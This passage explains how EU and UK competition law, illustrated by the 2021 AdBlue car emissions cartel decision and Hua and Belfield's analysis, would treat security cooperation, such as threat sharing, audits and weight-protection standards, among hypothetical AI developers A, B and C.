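The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) explain how it judges cooperation between competitors. They list prices, costs, capacity, customers and plans to enter a market as potentially sensitive information. General technical matters are usually safe to discuss. A could therefore tell C that a type of security hardware works well, but should not reveal that it plans to install it in its new data center next spring.

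If companies need to combine sensitive figures, the European Commission suggests using an independent trustee who collects the figures under nondisclosure agreements and returns only totals that nobody can trace to one company.

The guidelines also cover companies left out of a sharing group. If a shared database covers much of a market, a competitor that its members keep out may be at an unlawful disadvantage. Fair, objective, transparent and nondiscriminatory conditions for joining reduce the risk. The group may charge a fair fee and require newcomers to contribute data, so a sharing center could probably use a reciprocity rule to deter free riders.

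Security standards are usually lawful if every affected competitor can help write them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use them on fair terms. A binding standard may still be lawful, but the companies adopting it would need to examine its effects more carefully.

### The car emissions cartel

In July 2021, in the first cartel decision of its kind, the Commission fined carmakers for restricting technical development, without alleging that they had fixed prices or divided up customers.

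The case concerned a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car that uses more AdBlue can run cleaner, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. EU law set minimum emission standards, and the carmakers had the technology to do better.

Between June 25, 2009 and October 1, 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed these systems at regular technical meetings. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* reports that they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and an estimate of average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be fairly confident that the others would not try to win customers with a much cleaner car.

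The Commission called the carmakers' agreement a restriction by object. Article 101(1)(b) expressly mentions limits on technical development. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reports the Commission's view that the agreement restricted competition on features that mattered to customers. The Commission did not decide whether any car broke the emission limits. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group says that it consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognized this. The Commission still fined BMW, because an agreement that restricts competition by object is illegal even if a company doesn't follow it.

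| Company | Fine | Individual reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen group | €502.3 million | 45% for helping the investigation, 10% for settling |
| BMW | €372.8 million | 10% for settling |
| Daimler | None | Full immunity for revealing the cartel, which saved it about €727 million |

The Commission also reduced all the fines by 20% because the legal theory was new, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). The Commission dropped a related charge about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence. All three groups acknowledged taking part, unlike the American carmakers that settled similar allegations in 1969.

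A secret pact between A, B and C would also be fragile, because the first company to report it could receive immunity from fines, as Daimler did, while the other two had to pay.

### What the carmakers could do together

On the day of the decision, the European Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), listing eight kinds of cooperation it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal Commission decision. The table covers six of the eight, and the AI examples are analogies that neither authority has approved.

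| What the carmakers did | Why the department accepted it | Similar work by A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | Set minimum rules for storing weights |
| Developed software for AdBlue dosing | Each adapted it to its own cars | Develop a program that detects bulk copying |
| Focused joint work on liquid AdBlue systems | Each could develop and sell other technologies | Research one method of protecting weights |
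| Standardized the opening for refilling | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | Use one format for threat indicators |
| Discussed a network of refill points | They could share demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Estimate how many security assessors the industry needs |
| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | Give lawmakers joint advice on AI security |

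The department also accepted discussions of AdBlue quality and of when a car should warn its driver to refill. It thought the warnings were unlikely to affect which car people bought.

A and B could therefore help C reach a required security level, but the three should not agree that nobody will exceed it. Suppose they require two people to approve any copying of weights. The rule is a floor if A may require a third approval and advertise it. If all three promise never to require more than two, because extra checks slow down researchers, they have agreed on a ceiling. A bank or a government might choose a model by how well its weights are guarded, though the developers might argue that customers don't.

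An agreement can set a ceiling on security without stating one. If A, B and C agreed to install a new protection in 2028, as in the earlier comparison with the American carmakers, the agreement would impose a ceiling until then unless each company was free to install it sooner.

Companies also turn a standard into a ceiling if they agree to hide how far they exceed it. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million in a separate cartel case over recycling old cars, partly for agreeing not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled. That agreement reduced the pressure to do more than the law required. A security certificate that shows only "pass" may be fine, but A, B and C should stay free to tell customers that they exceed the standard.

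### Hua and Belfield on AI cooperation

A few months before the car emissions decision, Hua and Belfield published an analysis of 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies. They used older Commission guidelines, but their main points still fit the current ones.

They think having competitors inspect one another is risky. An engineer from A who inspected C would see recent, unpublished details of C's research. An independent institute could usually do the same job, which makes it hard to prove that the inspection has to involve a rival. If only competitors have the necessary skills, they should share only what the inspection requires and promise not to use that information for anything else.

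An outside auditor reduces the antitrust risk only if it keeps each developer's secrets from the others. European courts have held a Swiss consultancy liable for helping to run a chemicals cartel, even though it didn't sell the chemicals. If passing the audit gives a developer a significant commercial advantage, every developer should be able to apply for it.

Lending staff can be lawful if a legitimate joint project can't work without it, but convenience is not enough. Hua and Belfield doubt that even strict contracts would stop a researcher on loan from revealing too much. Their example is joint research, however, and an investigator from A who spends three days removing an intruder from C's network needs to learn much less about C's plans.

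They consider a "heads-up", in which a developer tells its rivals about a coming release so that they can raise safety concerns, to be riskier. The message reveals future plans, and the discussion could become an agreement to delay the product. They suggest asking an independent body to review the product against published criteria instead. They think voluntary advice on publishing risky research is legally safe, but that a binding ban could be a restriction by object. A developer might be able to publish a redacted version or share the work with a trusted group instead.

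Hua and Belfield aim to make cooperation lawful, so they don't try to measure how much of it competition law prevents. Their advice works well for audits and threat reports, where an intermediary can remove sensitive details, but it can do little for a joint pause, because the delay itself restricts competition.

Applied to the six test cases, European law gives much the same results as ordinary US law. These are again predictions.

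| What A, B and C do | Likely result under Article 101 |
|---|---|
| Share an attacker's network address | Very low risk |
| Share a list of accounts banned for distillation | Fairly low risk if they omit names and spending, and each decides whom to ban |
| Share the date of a coming training run | High risk, possibly a restriction by object |
| Share security budgets | High risk unless the figures are old and combined |
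| Refuse C the threat feed until it passes an audit | Depends on how badly C needs the feed and whether the conditions are fair |
| Agree not to train larger models before reaching a security level | Probably a restriction by object, and very hard to defend |

### EU rules that encourage sharing

Two EU laws encourage companies to exchange threat information, but neither creates an antitrust exemption. Article 29 of the NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires member countries to ensure that covered organizations, including cloud providers, can voluntarily share information about threats, near misses, vulnerabilities and attackers' methods. Companies outside its scope can also take part where relevant. The directive's introduction says that sharing arrangements should comply with EU competition and data protection rules.

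Article 45 of DORA, a regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, lets banks, insurers and similar companies share threat information within trusted communities, provided they respect guidelines on competition policy. A frontier developer might take part as a technology supplier, though it is not a financial firm.

These laws still help, because they show that EU lawmakers consider such sharing legitimate. But the European Commission warns that companies must not use an EU law that provides for sharing as a cover for revealing their market strategy, or more technical detail than the law requires. A would therefore have to leave launch dates out of its warnings.

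The EU's AI Act puts more direct pressure on C. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models, and the buildings and equipment that hold them, with adequate cybersecurity. C must meet this requirement anyway, so A and B don't need an agreement to impose it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, and adopt suitable protections for unreleased weights. The code also encourages companies to share methods and infrastructure for evaluating models, but it does not create a threat feed or require one company to warn another about an attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused,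 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Britain

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a rule very similar to the EU's, known as the Chapter I prohibition, and the conditions for exemption are also similar. Hua and Belfield note that British courts could gradually interpret the rule differently now that Britain has left the EU. So far, the official British guidance has stayed close to the EU's. When the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consulted on its guidelines in 2023, the In-house Competition Lawyers' Association welcomed a draft that closely followed the Commission's. The CMA published the final version that August.

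Since January 2025 the Chapter I prohibition has also covered agreements that companies carry out abroad, if they are likely to have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects on trade in the UK. A pact between A, B and C could therefore lead to separate British and EU fines, as happened in the recycling case. The CMA fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies about £78 million on the same day that the Commission announced its own fines.

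Developers can ask the Commission for advice before they cooperate, and it may issue an informal guidance letter if their plan raises a new legal question. In July 2025 it sent such letters to port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and to carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licenses as a group. A letter on mutual security audits could settle some of the questions Hua and Belfield raise, although it would not bind national courts. For environmental agreements, the CMA goes further and promises not to fine companies that discussed their plans with it in advance and followed its advice. That promise doesn't cover agreements on AI security.
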